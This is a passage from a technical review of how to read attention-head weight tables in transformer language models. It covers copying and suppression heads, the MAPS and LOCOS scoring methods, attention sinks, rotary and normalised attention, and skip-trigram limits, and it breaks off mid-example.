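Other heads have large negative diagonal entries and suppress repeats. In one head of Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023, this holds for all 113 names tested, and the entry for the name itself is the lowest of roughly 50,000 in its column. Pointwise mutual information has the wrong sign for this head taken alone, since seeing a name does not make it less likely to recur. A suppression head makes sense only as a correction to other parts of the model. In "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", for example, heads that copy names could raise "Tom" as well as "Anna", and something has to lower "Tom" again. The sum of a copying head and a suppression head could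 therefore be a log-probability table even if one of the two heads has the opposite sign.

A negative diagonal can have another explanation. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$. They suggest these heads may delete information from the residual stream to make room for later layers, in which case their effect on the logits may be incidental.

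Large entries off the diagonal map one token to another. Pythia 12B has a successor head for years. For each of 147 years, such as 1728, the following year is among the ten highest entries in the column. In one GPT-2 xl head, the capital is among the top ten entries for 42 of 43 countries. Some off-diagonal entries are a kind of copying. The word "Ralph" is usually a single token after a space, but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to the whole word and raise the logit of "alph", which completes the name after "R".

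### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues use a single number, based on the eigenvalues of the output-value table, to measure whether a head copies. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same combination. For example, an eigenvector might have positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to a plural word would make other plural words more likely. This measure can therefore detect a head that copies grammatical number without copying any individual word.

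Calculating the eigenvalues takes little compute, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Moving $W_V W_E$ to the front of the product gives $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the researchers saw when they looked through the tables.

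The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so the test measures copying on average. It can give the wrong answer for individual tokens, as in this made-up table:

| Next token | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to A lowers the logit of A and raises that of B. The head raises B's logit relative to A's whichever token it attends to. A head that simply promotes common tokens could pass the test in the same way.

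The test also misses any map from one token to a different one. Suppose a head maps each day of the week to the next with an entry of 1, and all its other entries are zero. Its seven nonzero eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle in the complex plane, so they add up to zero. The test therefore gives this successor head about the same score as a random matrix, even though its mapping is perfectly regular.

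Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. They also consider alternatives, such as counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. This count is easier to interpret and extends naturally to pairs of different tokens.

### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva built that extension and called it MAPS, for "Mapping Attention head ParameterS". They wrote 20 lists of word pairs, each expressing one relation, such as country to capital, verb to past tense, word to first letter or English to Spanish. A head's score for a relation $R$ is the fraction of pairs for which the second word is near the top of the first word's column:

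$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_{\cdot s})\,\big] .$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $M_{\cdot s}$ is the column for $s$. To find suppression, they applied the same formula to the column with its signs reversed.

MAPS was run on GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For most models, $k$ was 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. For the Llama models, these values were raised to 3 and 25 because their vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more ways to write the same word, including several forms of the German "bitte" for "please". A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

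Random weights almost never reach that threshold, even though it sounds low. Elhelo and Geva replaced the output-value products with random matrices of matching mean and standard deviation. In five of the models, none of the random matrices reached the threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

A high score doesn't establish what a head stores. If a head's column for "France" held pointwise mutual information, "Paris" would be near the top, and so would "French" and many other words associated with France. The score for capitals can't distinguish such a head from one that stores only capitals. Many heads passed for several relations, and in GPT-2 xl 38% of the qualifying heads covered more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). The scores also depend only on which tokens are near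 the top of a column, not on the size of the entries, and the lists of pairs are not counts from text. MAPS shows that output-value tables contain recognisable associations, but it doesn't test whether the entries are log-probabilities.

To check the scores against running models, Elhelo and Geva used prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix and calculated the same score from the result. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. It was lower for some other relations, including word to last letter (0.36) and worker to workplace (0.45). When they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, the correlation for last letters rose to 0.67, so part of the discrepancy comes from heads attending to other tokens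 in the prompt.

The method also works fairly well for words made of several tokens, which have no column of their own. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was at most 0.05 below the single-token figure. Both sides of these comparisons use the unembedding matrix, so they test whether a bare embedding is a good substitute for what a head reads in context, not whether the head's output affects the prediction.

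A second experiment tested that by removing heads. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". For comparison they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The accuracies for country to capital were:

| Model | Heads removed | Before | Without the top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
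|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The damage was fairly specific. In GPT-2 xl, removing the capital heads changed accuracy on an unrelated task only from 0.71 to 0.72. But capitals are one of the clearest cases. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads that scored for noun to pronoun had no effect on that task, and in Llama-3.1 8B, removing 54 English-to-Spanish heads slightly improved translation. The removed sets also included heads well below the 15% threshold. For country to capital in Llama-3.1 8B, the set contained 19 heads, of which only 5 qualified.

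Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small in operation to trace how it determines which of two people a sentence refers to. They identified three heads that copy names and two that suppress them, and MAPS classified all five correctly. MAPS found 21 other name-copying heads, 6 of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups that take over when the main heads are disabled. It missed one backup copying head and one backup suppression head.

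A list of 20 relations can only find what its compilers thought to include. To find a head's most prominent operations without such a list, one could look at the largest entries in the whole table. But tokens with long embeddings tend to have large entries whatever the head does, and the top entries may all come from one column. Elhelo and Geva instead ranked source tokens by how much the head's output-value product stretches them:

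$$\sigma_a = \frac{\lVert W_O W_V e_a \rVert}{\lVert e_a \rVert},$$

where $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$. They took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, listed the top five entries in each column, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 xl these lists had almost nothing in common with the largest entries of the table.

GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Some patterns were unexpected, such as mapping each period of time to a longer one (day to month, month to year, year to decade). In a human check, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases, so the 62% is a rough figure. A pattern in 30 selected columns also may not hold for the other 50,000.

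### Measuring what a head writes in context

MAPS ignores the query-key weights, so it can find a head that maps France to Paris even if that head rarely attends to country names. Many other methods score heads only by where they attend. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses both where a head attends and what it outputs to find the heads that models use to answer a question from a long text when the answer requires interpretation instead of copying. Such a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki".

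Their method, LOCOS, runs the model and calculates how much each earlier position $j$ contributes, through a given head, to the logit of the correct next token $y$:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\, u_y^\top W_O v_j ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. If the value $v_j$ came from a bare embedding, this would be the attention weight times an entry of the output-value table. LOCOS uses the actual value from the running model, so it doesn't have to assume that the stream still looks like the original token.

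The head's score is the total contribution from the relevant passage minus the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In Gema and colleagues' illustration, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5. The subtraction removes effects that don't depend on the passage, such as a tendency to promote common words everywhere.

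They tested LOCOS on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with questions that share few or no words with the relevant passage. To disable a head, they replaced its queries with their average, so that its attention no longer depended on the current token. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an earlier method, which selects heads that attend to the token about to be generated, reduced it only to 0.292.

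The two methods differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show how much the output-value weights contributed. To measure this, Gema and colleagues repeated the LOCOS calculation with the attention weight alone in place of $\phi_j$. Ablating the 50 heads chosen this way reduced quality to 0.148 on Qwen3-8B and to 0.346 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.077 for LOCOS. The methods were about equal on two models. Attention alone did better on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads reduced quality to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. So knowing what a head writes usually helped to identify the important heads, but the attention weights already contained much of the information.

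Disabling 50 heads that raise the correct answer's logit mainly from outside the relevant passage left the scores near their original level, so raising that logit does not by itself explain the harm from disabling the top LOCOS heads. Disabling the top LOCOS heads also left the models' arithmetic and recall of well-known facts almost intact, so these heads do something more specific than support the models' output in general.

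### Where the reading goes wrong

The standard deviations in layer normalisation vary between contexts. Dividing by them scales every entry in a column equally, so it can't change the order of entries within a column, but it can change the relative sizes of different columns. If the final stream's standard deviation is twice as large in one context as in another, the same vector from a head moves the logits half as far. So a difference between two entries of $M$, unlike a difference between two log-probabilities, has no fixed meaning until someone chooses typical values for the two standard deviations. Elhage and colleagues also warn that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare because they pass through different normalisations.

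A bias on the values adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, and so does the folded constant from layer normalisation. Leaving these out doesn't change the differences between columns, but it can change which tokens are at the top of every column, which is what MAPS measures. Elhelo and Geva left the biases out of their tables but included the value bias when they ran the models. The correlations were mostly high anyway, so the omission probably matters little for most of their relations.

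The most serious problem is that many heads produce output that later layers use. This output may change what another head attends to or activate part of a feed-forward layer, and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix can then give a list of unrelated tokens. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of the heads in each middle and upper layer, but in only 20% to 60% in the early and final layers. A head with an unreadable table may still have a function, and describing it may require features instead of tokens.

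LOCOS has the same limitation because it also maps a head's output directly to the logits. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for later layers with a tuned lens, a linear map trained to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at a given layer. On Gemma-3-27B, they found two heads in layer 11 this way that the direct calculation had missed, but most high-scoring heads were still in later layers. The tuned lens is linear, so it can't reproduce what a feed-forward layer does to a head's output.

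They therefore also measured the effect of single heads by experiment. They ran each model on a text without the relevant passage, inserted one head's output from a run with the passage, and recorded how far the correct answer's logit rose relative to its strongest rival. This measurement includes every route from the head to the prediction. On Qwen3-8B, only 2 of the 10 heads with the largest effects were also in the top 10 for LOCOS, and on Gemma-3-12B only 3 were. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS gave high scores to several first-layer heads that had little effect when inserted alone. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may do the same job, so that each makes little difference by itself. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

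## Reading the query-key weights

The query-key weights control how much a head attends to each token. An attention score is meaningful only relative to the scores of all the other positions in the text, because the softmax normalizes them together. The scores also depend on the tokens' positions, which the query-key table leaves out.

### Expanding the score

GPT-2 represents position by adding a learned position embedding $p_j$ to the token embedding $e_j$ before the first layer. The score in a first-layer head therefore contains a term for every pairing of token or position on the query side with token or position on the key side. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out this expansion for GPT-2 small. They folded the linear part of layer normalisation into the weights and kept the division by the standard deviations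 $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, so the result is exact. With $A$ for the folded query-key product, it is

$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top A e_j + e_i^\top A p_j + p_i^\top A e_j + p_i^\top A p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{c^\top e_j + c^\top p_j}{\sigma_j} .$$

The vector $c = W_K^\top b_Q$ comes from the bias $b_Q$ that GPT-2 adds to every query. The key bias drops out because, as Morrow showed, it has no effect on attention.

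| Term | Formula | Effect on attention in heads 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| token-token | $e_i^\top A e_j$ | large |
| token-position | $e_i^\top A p_j$ | small |
| position-token | $p_i^\top A e_j$ | small |
| position-position | $p_i^\top A p_j$ | large |
| bias-token | $c^\top e_j$ | large |
| bias-position | $c^\top p_j$ | large |

The token-token term is the query-key table. The position-position term is a table of only 1,024 by 1,024 entries, because GPT-2's context is 1,024 tokens long. The bias terms are one number per token and one per position.

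Kamoda and colleagues subtracted one term at a time, recalculated the attention weights, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the original ones. Comparing the terms' raw sizes would be misleading, because a large term has no effect if it is the same for every key. The last column of the table shows the results. The two mixed terms have the least effect, so token content and position influence a head's attention almost separately in this layer.

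Something similar may hold more widely. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) describes the query-key products of most heads in pretrained models as the sum of a low-rank part that handles position, a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens token effects, and noise. The mixed terms between position and token then vanish, though the paper calls this a heuristic.

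### Comparing entries within a row

Each row of the query-key table belongs to one current token, and only the differences within a row affect attention. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the row for "Jackson" has 9 for "Michael" and 8 for "the", while the row for "iens" has 6 for "sap" and 2 for "the". If both candidates are present and position is ignored, "Jackson" attends to "Michael" 2.7 times as much as to "the", while "iens" attends to "sap" 55 times as much as to "the". The preference for "Michael" is therefore much weaker than the preference for "sap", even though "Michael" has the higher score.

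The largest entries in the whole table can come from rows with a high constant added to every entry, rather than from token pairs with a strong preference. Subtracting each row's mean removes the constant, but the plain mean over 50,000 tokens mostly reflects tokens that rarely appear in the context. A mean weighted by token frequency better reflects the tokens the head encounters. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to make the rows comparable.

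Constants that belong to a column do affect attention. If "the" has a low score for every query, it gets less attention everywhere. The bias-token term is a column constant, so leaving it out changes how tokens compare within every row.

### What the token-token term contains

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, many of the highest-scoring pairs are pieces of words and names. For the current token "iens", the two highest-scoring earlier tokens in head 7 are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Interpretability researchers call the joining of such pieces detokenization. In head 1, the largest entries lie on the diagonal, so the head attends to earlier copies of the current token.

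Kamoda and colleagues then compared the table with bigram counts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. For each current token, they ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens by their token-token score and checked whether high ranks went to the tokens that often come immediately before it. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over current tokens, AUROC was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6. Four of the 12 heads were below 0.5, including head 1 at 0.40.

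This compares a query-key table directly with a statistic of text, but the statistic runs backwards, from a token to the one before it, so the match isn't with next-token probabilities. AUROC also uses only the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish between counts, probabilities and log-probabilities, which all rank the tokens within a row the same way. Pointwise mutual information would rank them differently because it discounts common tokens.

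The bias-token term shows some sign of such a discount. In head 7 its Spearman correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so the head favours rare tokens whatever the current token is. In head 1 the correlation is −0.31. If the scores were log posteriors of the kind derived earlier, they would contain $-\log P(a)$, which also favours rare tokens. However, a rank correlation doesn't show that the term has the right size, and the heads may favour rare tokens simply because they are more informative.

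In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick read the early layers of BERT more informally. BERT is an older model that uses the text on both sides of a word. He multiplied a word's embedding by the query-key product and listed the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings were closest in direction to the result. For "drive", one first-layer head gave "disk", "flash" and "wheel", which could settle the intended meaning of "drive". Another gave "make" and its variants for words as different as "happy", "sad" and "freedom", which looks more like a column effect than a set of separate associations. McCormick chose his examples by skimming, and his similarity measure ignores the length of the embeddings, which affects real scores.

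### Positional kernels

The remaining large terms depend on position. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the bias-position term rises almost steadily with position. Since a token can't attend to later positions, this favours the most recent ones. The position-position term rises and falls like a wave but also favours nearby positions. Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, which left attention concentrated on the last few tokens and nearly erased the wave. The result resembled the average attention on real text for head 7 but not for head 1, because the preference for identical tokens dominates in head 1.

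The LessWrong post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* turns this into a way of describing a whole attention pattern. For a fixed current token and position, the query is a fixed vector. If the normalisation is roughly constant, the score of position $j$ is the sum of a part that depends on $j$ and a part that depends on the token $a_j$ found there. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, $\pi_j f(a_j)$. With $\pi_j$ scaled to sum to one, the attention weight is

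$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{\pi_j f(a_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \pi_k f(a_k)} .$$

The list of $\pi_j$ is the positional kernel. It is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same.

Suppose a kernel gives three positions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tokens there have content factors of 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The middle token gets the most attention, although the kernel value is higher at the first position.

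The kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer depend only slightly on the current token, and the post uses them, together with the content factors, to sort the 12 heads:

| Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | attend mostly to the previous five tokens and join pieces of words |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | spread attention over about 50 tokens, with exponential decay |
| 1, 5 | attend to earlier copies of the current token |
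| 11 | unclear |

This classification doesn't match the AUROC ranking. Heads 0 and 6 scored higher than heads 3 and 4 on the bigram comparison, but their kernels are much too wide to pick out the immediately preceding token. The token-token table shows which tokens a head prefers, but only the kernel shows whether the head can single them out in the preceding position.

The separation is approximate because layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on both token and position. The post finds that the resulting scale stays between 0.15 and 0.175. The error is proportional to the positional part of the score, so it is negligible around position 500, where that part is near zero. Around position 1,000 the positional part is about 5, so a 15% variation in the normalisation, the largest the post reports, would shift the score by 0.75 and change $\pi_j$ by a factor of about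 two. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) shows that the lengths of the position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which helps to keep the normalisation stable.

The denominator is a more basic problem because it depends on all the tokens in the context. It can still be predictable for a head with a wide kernel. If tokens were drawn independently, its variance would be the variance of the content factor $f$ multiplied by $\sum_j \pi_j^2$. If the standard deviation of $f$ equalled its mean, the denominator's standard deviation would be about 14% of its mean for a head that spreads evenly over 50 tokens and 58% for one that spreads evenly over three. In the six wide heads, the denominator depends mostly on position, though less so in head 6, which favours keywords, and head 8, which favours function words such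 as "the". Its typical value can't be read from the weights alone and has to be measured by running some text through the model.

### The null option

In those six heads, the end-of-text marker that begins a document has a large content factor. For the first 50 or so positions it increases the denominator, so all the other tokens get less attention. This is a mild case of an attention sink, a position (usually the first) that absorbs attention a head does not use elsewhere. Attention weights have to sum to one, so when no other token is relevant, the weight can go to the sink.

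A sink changes how we should read the other scores. Suppose two ordinary tokens have scores of 2 and 0.

| | No sink | Sink with score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the token with score 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Attention to the token with score 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Attention to the sink | none | 0.87 |
| Attention to the higher-scoring token if its score rises from 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The ratio between the two ordinary tokens' attention weights is 7.4 in both cases, so the table still gives their relative attention correctly. But with a sink, the head writes much less about either token, and the amount depends on how their scores compare with the sink's. Without knowing the sink's score, we can't tell from a row of the table whether the head will be active.

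In BERT, the null option is partly visible in the query-key table. Many of McCormick's lists begin with the special tokens BERT adds to its input. In one second-layer head, "couch" had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the marker at the start of the input, compared with 0.17 for the highest-scoring ordinary token.

In GPT-2 the attention sink is the first position, whichever token is there, so the table doesn't contain it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to the query bias, which shifts each position's score by an amount that is the same for every query. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position embedding into a vector with a few extremely large coordinates. In later layers, the product of the query bias and the key matrix has its largest weights on those same coordinates, so the first position gets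 a very high score.

To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average attention to the first position in the upper layers. They used 300 short extracts of ordinary text, mathematics and code.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Setting the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Giving the first position the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
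| Setting the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zeroing the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zeroing the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Attention to the first position requires that position's embedding but barely depends on which token is there. The query bias accounts for only part of this attention, since nearly half of it remains without the bias.

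Attention sinks can also arise in other ways. In GPT-2's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues attribute the sink to layer normalisation. The first position has an unusually large standard deviation, and dividing its negative score by that number brings the score close to zero, above the scores of other positions. Many later models have sinks but no query bias, and some have no position embeddings, so a reader can't look for the null option in any single term of the weights.

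### A softmax law with three constants

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested whether a few fixed scores, including one for the sink, can predict how strongly a head attends. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabelled sentence. Many upper-layer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of sentences in the same class as the last one, and copy those labels.

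Suppose that a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match. Set the score of non-matching labels to 0, and let matching labels have score $L$ and the sink score $L_{\text{sink}}$. If all other positions add $r$ to the denominator, the attention on the matching labels is

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}} .$$

Each head has three constants, $L$, $r$ and $L_{\text{sink}}$. Only two can be determined from $m$, because $r$ and $e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$ appear only as a sum. Gao and Gao fitted the constants to attention weights measured in the running models, so their fit tests the softmax description, not a table computed from weights.

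They fitted the constants on prompts with 12 labelled sentences and two to six classes. The formula reproduced the attention to within 0.1 for 127 of the 140 heads that attended noticeably to labels in Qwen3-4B, and for 124 of 125 such heads in Llama-3.2-3B. They used the same constants to predict attention on prompts with only one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

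The prediction failed on prompts with 18 labelled sentences. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula predicted too much attention for 92% to 94% of the heads. In one Qwen head, the total attention to matching labels was 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. The formula would have predicted about 0.25 for nine if the rest of the denominator had stayed the same.

The sink's share of attention also stayed nearly constant in the sharpest Qwen heads, between 0.34 and 0.36, regardless of the number of matching labels or the length of the prompt. Fixed scores can't produce this, because every extra label adds to the softmax denominator and should reduce the sink's share. The scores must therefore change with the context. A fixed table may still correctly show that these heads prefer matching labels, but it will give the wrong amount of attention to those labels in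 longer prompts.

A change in the sink's score can also take a head from nearly inactive to active while barely changing its relative scores for the labels. In Qwen, a signal that some label has already appeared twice lowers the sink's score relative to the matching labels. Across three heads that Gao and Gao examined, the drop was between 1.75 and 3.65, which multiplies the ratio of attention on matching labels to attention on the sink by 6 to 38. The score gap between matching and non-matching labels grew by less than 0.5.

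### Rotary positions

Most recent models have no position embeddings to expand. They use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to position. The rotations partly cancel in the dot product, leaving only the distance $\Delta = i - j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Each distance has its own query-key product, and so its own table. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that applying suitable rotations to the inputs instead recovers a single fixed matrix, but the inputs then depend on position.

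A head's preferences can reverse with distance. For one pair of dimensions, the score at distance $\Delta$ is $\kappa \cos(\omega \Delta + \psi)$. The amplitude $\kappa$ and phase $\psi$ depend on the query and key tokens, while $\omega$ is the fixed rotation speed. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.1 radians per token and two candidate key tokens both have an amplitude of 1, with phases of 0 and −1.57. At distance 0 their scores are 1 and 0. At distance 10 they are 0.54 and 0.84, so the order reverses. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes from this formula that a clean positional factor is difficult to isolate. In general, rotary heads have no positional kernel that applies to all tokens.

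The rotation speeds fall geometrically from one pair to the next, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains. With the common base of 10,000 and 128 dimensions, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 0.0001. A head that relies on slow pairs is easier to read because its table is almost the same at distance 1 as at distance 1,000.

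Bento proposes a measure of how far a head departs from this ideal. He separates the product into its value at distance zero, $G(0)$, and a remainder $P(\Delta)$, then averages the ratio of their squared sizes over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on:

$$\rho = \operatorname*{mean}_{\Delta}\, \frac{\lVert P(\Delta) \rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0) \rVert_F^2} .$$

If $\rho$ is zero, one table is exact for all these distances. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, $\rho$ tended to be low for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed it. The Spearman correlation between $\rho$ and a measure of induction ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads were always among the lowest 30% by $\rho$. This makes sense because induction heads need to find matching content at any distance.

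However, $\rho$ measures how strongly a head could respond to position, not how strongly it does so on real text. It also counts parts of the query-key product that have no effect on the softmax, though Bento expects weight decay to keep those small. A low $\rho$ means that one matrix works at many distances, but that matrix may still not be readable as a table of token pairs.

For a head with a high $\rho$, one can still compute the table at the distance that matters, such as distance 1 for a head that attends to the previous token. The output-value table doesn't require choosing a distance because, as *RoVE* (2026) notes, rotary encoding leaves the output-value product a single fixed matrix. *RoVE* proposes a design that rotates the values too, which would give the output-value table a separate version for each distance as well.

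### Normalised queries and shared keys

Some models, including Qwen3, also rescale each query and key to a fixed length and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain before taking the dot product. This query-key normalisation prevents the scores from growing too large during training, but the score is no longer bilinear, because doubling a query or key vector leaves the score unchanged instead of doubling it.

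*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains how query and key lengths affect ordinary attention. A longer query scales its whole row of scores, which makes attention sharper. A longer key scales one token's scores for all queries. Normalisation removes most of both effects. If we ignored it when reading Qwen's weights, we would therefore get the sharpness of each row wrong. We could also get the order of tokens within a row wrong, because the keys that normalisation shrinks most would look too important.

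In the first layer, each token has one query and one key, so we can normalise both before multiplying them and still get a token-by-token table at each distance. In later layers, the lengths of the query and key depend on everything earlier layers have written. If we run the model to measure these two lengths, the score again splits into a sum of terms, but the weights alone don't determine the scale of those terms.

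Normalisation also limits the size of the entries. With 128 dimensions and all gains equal to 1, a score must lie between −11.3 and 11.3. The gains can raise this limit, and *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) describes normalisation as moving control of the scale from the input to the gains. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score still grew during training before levelling off, and attributes this to growth in the gains. Anyone comparing such a table with log-probabilities has to include the gains.

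Grouped-query attention causes a milder problem. To save memory, several heads share the same keys and values but keep their own queries. Qwen3-4B has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values in each layer, and Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads and 8 sets. Each head still has its own query-key table, computed the same way, but the tables in a group are not independent. Four stacked tables that share 128-dimensional keys have a combined rank of at most 128, whereas with separate keys the rank could reach 512. If all four heads favour the same rare tokens, the cause may be their shared key matrix, and counting them as four separate findings would overstate the evidence.

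## How the two tables combine into a prediction

Predicting the next token from the weights of a one-layer model requires both tables. The output-value table gives what a token would contribute if it got all the attention, and the query-key table gives the scores that determine how much it gets. Combining them is hard because the softmax makes the attention on each token depend on every other token in the text.

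### Skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues claimed that a one-layer model without feed-forward layers is an ensemble of a bigram table and several tables of skip-trigrams, all of which can be read from the weights without running the model. A skip-trigram is a pattern "A ... B, then C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely. In one of their models, for example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The query-key table has a high score for "Israel" when the current token is "K", and the output-value table has a high entry for "nes" in the column for "Israel".

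Most of the heads examined mainly copy. They attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise their logits. For example, an earlier "lambda" makes "lambda" more likely after the dollar sign and backslash that open a LaTeX formula, and an earlier "nbsp" makes "nbsp" more likely after the symbols that precede it in HTML.

In this picture, the effect of a head on the logit of $y$, with current token $b$ and earlier token $a$, is a product of two factors:

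$$\text{effect}(a, b, y) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, y) .$$

The attention gives $f_1$ and the output-value table gives $f_2$. Neither factor contains both the current token $b$ and the predicted token $y$, so the head can't adjust its prediction for particular pairs of the two. Suppose that full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay", that "in" puts 0.8 of its attention on "keep", and that "at" puts 0.6 on it. The head then adds 3.2 to both scores after "in" and 2.4 to both after "at", so it raises the mistaken "keep in bay" as much as "keep in mind", and "keep at mind" as much as "keep at bay".

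| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| keep ... at | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The head correctly promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" just as much. Elhage and colleagues call such unwanted skip-trigrams bugs and found them often. They think the head probably helps the model overall despite the bugs, though they didn't measure how much the bugs raise the loss. The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" appears earlier. A second head would solve the problem if "in" attended to "keep" in one head and "at" attended to "keep" in the other.

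### What skip-trigrams cannot express

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that one-layer models can compute more than any set of skip-trigrams can (cited in Adhikari, 2025, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*). His example is a language with only four texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three.

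Skip-trigrams add up, so the logit of T minus the logit of F would be a number for the first letter, plus a number for the second, plus a constant for Q. Call these $f$, $g$ and $k$. The two texts that end in T require

$$f(A) + g(C) + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(B) + g(D) + k > 0 ,$$

and the two that end in F require

$$f(A) + g(D) + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(B) + g(C) + k < 0 .$$

Adding the first pair shows that $f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) + 2k$ is positive, and adding the second pair shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of numbers works.

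Two attention heads can nevertheless solve the task, for example with these scores for the query from Q:

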